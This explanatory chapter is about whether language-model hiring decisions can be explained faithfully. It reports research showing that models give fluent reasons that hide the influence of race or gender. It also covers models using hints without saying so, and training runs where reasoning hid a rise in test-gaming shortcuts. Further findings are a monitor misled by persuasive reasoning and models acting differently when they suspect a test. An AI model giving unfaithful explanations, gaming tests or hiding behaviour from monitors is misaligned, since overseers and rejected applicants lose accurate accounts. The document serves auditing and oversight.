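The hiring program in the AI Act example gave the recruiter only a number. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can rank the same 200 applicants and write a fluent paragraph of reasons for each. An employer could copy that paragraph into a rejection letter and appear to give the explanation that Article 86 will require. But experiments show that such paragraphs are often unfaithful, because they leave out something that decided the outcome.

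### From a CV to a "no"

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The employer's program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a job description and the CV. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a long list of numbers. Many layers, usually with billions of parameters in total, then recombine these numbers, as the small neural network did with its 50 features. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The model then gives every possible next token a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

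Suppose the only plausible answers to "Should we interview this person?" are "Yes" and "No", with scores $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the scores for "Yes" and "No" are 2.0 and 1.6, the probability of "Yes" is about 60%. If a different first name lowers the score for "Yes" to 1.5, the probability falls to about 48%, and a program that always picks the more likely answer rejects the applicant. The same drop would not change the decision for an applicant whose score for "Yes" was 4.

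If the model writes its answer first and its reasons afterwards, the reasons cannot have influenced the answer. Developers therefore often have the model write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so this reasoning can affect the decision. "Reasoning models" get extra training in writing long chains of thought before they answer.

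The model has the whole CV as input, including the name. The name can shift the final scores directly, or it can change which facts appear in the reasoning. With a woman's name on the CV, the model might cite eight years of project work, while with a man's name on the same CV, it might cite a missing certificate. Both facts are true, and each explanation reasonably supports its answer. A reviewer could check every sentence without finding an error or learning that the name affected the result.

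Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes, and found that the model could still reach the correct answer. In those cases, the answer did not depend on the written steps.

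### Sixty-three résumés that got two answers

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested how language models decide whom to interview. They took 120 real information technology résumés, removed nine very long ones, and changed the names to suggest the applicant's race (Black or white) or gender (male or female). Nothing else changed, so any consistent difference in interview rates had to come from those signals. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, such as a reminder of discrimination law.

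Earlier studies had found that such instructions work, and they did work in a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows how racial bias changed in three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet.

| Prompt | Difference in interview rates |
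|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes or no only | Close to zero |
| With Meta's company description, yes or no only | 6 to 9 percentage points |
| With Meta's description, reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | The bias returned |

Across models and prompts, the differences reached 12 points. Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the bias, but it persisted after they removed that language.

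In the conditions with significant bias, neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any written justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, a reasoning model, in a setting where interview rates were 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female applicants. On 63 résumés, the decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and the reasoning never acknowledged this.

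A few of those changes may have been due to chance, since a language model that picks its words partly at random can give different answers to the same file. Chance would not explain the overall gap. The experiment left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups, so its figures cannot be used to predict the bias at any particular employer. The results do show that a rejected man could receive a sensible explanation that omits the reason he was rejected. He would be worse off than the Finnish loan applicant, who at least learned that his sex had counted against him.

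Removing names from résumés would not solve the problem. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés, models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges.

### Hints that models used without mentioning them

It is easier to see what changed a model's answer to an exam question than what changed its hiring decision, because the exam question has an agreed correct answer. In April 2025 Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models exam questions with a hint about which answer to choose, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, in 39%.

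An explanation can omit a hint that influenced the answer without giving false reasons. Exame reports that in July 2026 Zaman and Srivastava showed that a hint can shape a model's written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness classified as faithful more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test. This fairly corrects the claim that the reasoning was unrelated to the answer, but it matters less to someone contesting a decision. If an applicant's gender determined which true facts the model wrote down, the applicant still needs to know that it did.

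Other work has looked for the problem without planting hints. One method is to ask a model two questions whose answers cannot both be "yes", such as whether Anna has more experience than Ben and whether Ben has more than Anna. If the model answers "yes" to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one argument is wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

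How much more faithful reasoning models are than ordinary ones depends on the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful, but notes that the comparison used only one type of hint. It also cites evidence that a model's reasoning may be more faithful than the answer shown to the user, a divergence that *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines in models anyone can download. An employer who keeps only the final answer may therefore be discarding the more informative text.

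Karvonen and Marks suggest that the faithfulness of a model's stated reasons also depends on the task. A model may need its written steps to solve a hard mathematical problem, so those steps are more likely to describe how it got the answer. But almost any CV contains something that would justify either an interview or a rejection. If they are right, faithful reasoning on mathematics is weak evidence that a model's reasons for rejecting applicants are faithful.

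### Training on outcomes and training on steps

Developers could try to train models to give better reasons. In outcome-based training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores only the result, and the training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For hiring, the result might be whether the model agreed with experienced recruiters. The reasoning affects the score only if it changes the answer, so the training does not require the reasoning to be complete.

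In step-based training, the grader also scores the reasoning. It might give one point for reading the dates of a job correctly, another for calculating the years of experience, and a third for applying the employer's minimum. This can correct mistakes such as reading "since 2019" as a job that ended in 2019, because the model would lose a point even if the applicant still got an interview. But the grader still sees only text. A model could earn every point even if the applicant's name changed the final answer, and it would lose points if it wrote "the applicant is a man" as a reason.

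Outcome-based training can also produce false reasons. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. Exame reports that the models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of recording their use of the hints.

A technical setting in training can affect whether a model's stated reasoning matches what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), told models about loopholes in a programming test and asked them not to use them. The models learned to use them anyway because this raised their scores. In one training run, a penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its original way of writing, and its stated reasoning stopped matching its behaviour. In a run without the penalty, the two matched. The penalty may have kept the reasoning looking normal while the reward changed the behaviour,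 but two runs are too few to establish a general rule.

### When acceptable reasons earn the reward

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning in one of Google's training runs. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that faulty software passes it.

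The detailed figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words in the reasoning that refer to shortcuts | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions contained more signs of shortcuts than before, even though open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by more than half. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. If those signs fairly reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there would have been 1,260 afterwards, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 112 to about 459.

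This run was small and did not contribute to any product, but comparison with a similar run makes the result fairly convincing. In the similar run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google tries to avoid training against its monitoring tools for this reason, according to passages the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

A regulator could cause the same problem in hiring. Suppose it reads employers' explanations and fines employers whose explanations mention a forbidden ground. One employer rejects 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the explanations mention a break for childcare. The employer could stop the model from considering such breaks, or it could have the software rewrite those explanations. The second option is cheaper. The regulator would no longer see the 50 bad explanations, but the same 50 people would still be rejected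 and would have lost their best evidence.

The penalty should therefore depend on whether the forbidden ground changed the decision. An inspector can test this by removing the childcare break from the CV and running the program again. If an explanation shows the problem, the employer should have to correct the decisions, but should not be worse off than a competitor whose software has the same problem but gives explanations that leave it out.

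Employers may also want to use a second language model to check thousands of explanations. In a security simulation, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra check GPT-6 Astra for rule violations. According to Exame, the checker missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions, and 51% when it was also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of cases or explain the decline, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. Still, a persuasive explanation can evidently mislead a language model as well as a person. An employer could have the checker assess the CV and the decision before giving it the reasons.

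### Looking at activations

Researchers can also examine the activations directly, as they do in the field of interpretability. Whoever runs the model can see every number, but finding out what the numbers mean is difficult.

Karvonen and Marks used activations to reduce the bias they had found. They ran a model on invented scenarios that differed in the race or gender of the person described, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, a particular combination of numbers that changes with gender, for example. They then moved each new applicant's activations to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

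$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Here $v$ is the list of activations, $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $b$ is the midpoint. The dot product $v \cdot u$ measures how far the applicant's activations lie along the direction.

Suppose the activations consist of just two numbers, which average (3, 1) for women and (1, 1) for men. The averages differ only in the first number, so $u$ is (1, 0) and the midpoint is 2. The correction changes a woman's activations of (2.8, 4) and a man's of (1.2, 4) to the same values, (2, 4). The second number, which might reflect their experience, stays the same. The real procedure also rescales the activations and repeats the correction at every layer and for every token.

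In the four downloadable models they tested, this usually reduced the bias to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the college was the only clue to an applicant's race, although the directions came from unrelated invented scenarios. This is good evidence that the models had been using information about race that never appeared in their stated reasoning. On a broad test of knowledge, one model lost 0.1 points and another lost 3.7.

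An employer could check a single rejection by running the application through the model with and without the correction. If the answer changes, gender or race probably influenced the decision, and a person should review the application. This test requires access to the model's activations. An employer that rents a commercial model over the internet normally receives only text, so the provider would have to run the test.

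An influence that nobody has thought to look for is harder to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description. The descriptions sometimes included a user's gender or occupation, which the model could infer from context.

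An auditor could use such a tool to discover that a hiring model had inferred an applicant's gender from an anonymous CV. That would not prove that gender affected the decision, because a model may represent a fact without using it. To test that, the auditor would have to change or remove the information and see whether the decision changes. The tool's training also does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, so they checked their findings with other methods.

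Hopes for a complete explanation have faded. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers thought they had found combinations of activations that each stood for a single concept, such as God. Some of these combinations turned out to respond to unrelated text, and different teams produced different maps of the same model.

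In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain models fully to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. An employer therefore could not promise every applicant a full account of how a language model reached its decision, even with the developer's help.

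Better models will not necessarily make this easier. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor advanced AI systems are weakening.

### What an employer can do now

An employer can test a language model without waiting for these tools, by changing the input. Suppose it runs 400 old CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The decision changes in 40 cases. In 30 of them only the CV with the woman's name gets an interview, and in 10 only the one with the man's name does, so the woman's name has a net advantage of 20 interviews in 400, or 5 percentage points. If the name had no systematic effect, the 40 changes should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur by chance only about one time in 450.

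Karvonen and Marks show that the employer has to run this test with its real prompt, including the company description and any instruction to be selective. A test with a simplified prompt could show no bias even if the system is biased in use. The test also detects only bias linked to the details the employer thinks to change. Names are an obvious place to start, but the employer should also vary colleges, career breaks and foreign qualifications.

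For a single applicant, the first step is to run the same file repeatedly, unchanged. If 40 out of 100 runs end in an interview, her rejection was partly due to chance, which is not apparent from the fluent reasons in her letter. The employer could then correct the disputed detail and repeat the runs. If the share of interviews rises from 40 to 90 percent, the detail clearly mattered.

These tests are possible only if the employer can recreate the decision. It should therefore record:

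- the exact version of the model
- the full prompt, including the company description
- the settings, such as how much randomness the program allows
- the CV as the model received it
- the complete output, including any reasoning the provider makes available

A provider may withdraw an old version of a model, and then nobody can rerun the decision. An employer that rents its model should test a sample of cases with altered details while the version is still available, or negotiate continued access.

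A more thorough solution is to stop the language model from deciding. The model could extract facts from each CV, and a points table could turn those facts into a score. For the accountant who came eleventh, the record would show the misread date beside the sentence it came from. The employer could correct the date and recalculate her score without asking the model why it made the mistake.

The extraction step remains opaque, but people can compare its results with the CV if the model extracts only facts. If it also extracts a rating such as "communication skills: 3 out of 5", it is judging the applicant again and the bias can return. The employer should require a supporting quotation for each fact and have people check a sample of the results, including whether errors are more common in CVs from other countries.

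A points table may overlook a good applicant with an unusual career, so this design could be less accurate. An employer can estimate the difference by comparing both systems on past applications. It should also consider whether it needs a general language model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared the accuracy and bias of several language models with those of a model built specifically for hiring, and an employer could reasonably ask for the same comparison before buying a system.

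### What the Commission can examine

The employer usually did not build the language model, and the AI Act has separate rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate such a model to assess compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks that could affect the whole EU. It may request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. The article does not mention activations, but "technical means" could arguably cover them.

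The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, so the delay for high-risk systems does not affect them. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power would help a rejected applicant only indirectly. The Commission would examine the model but not the employer's prompt, so a favourable finding would not clear the employer. The national authority responsible for hiring systems would have to test the model with the prompt the employer used.

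Models can also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. In an OpenAI study from November 2026 that Exame describes, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions examined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 that it was treating a situation as a test even though it did not say so in its output. An authority could reduce this problem by replaying real applications from an employer's records, changing only one detail in each.
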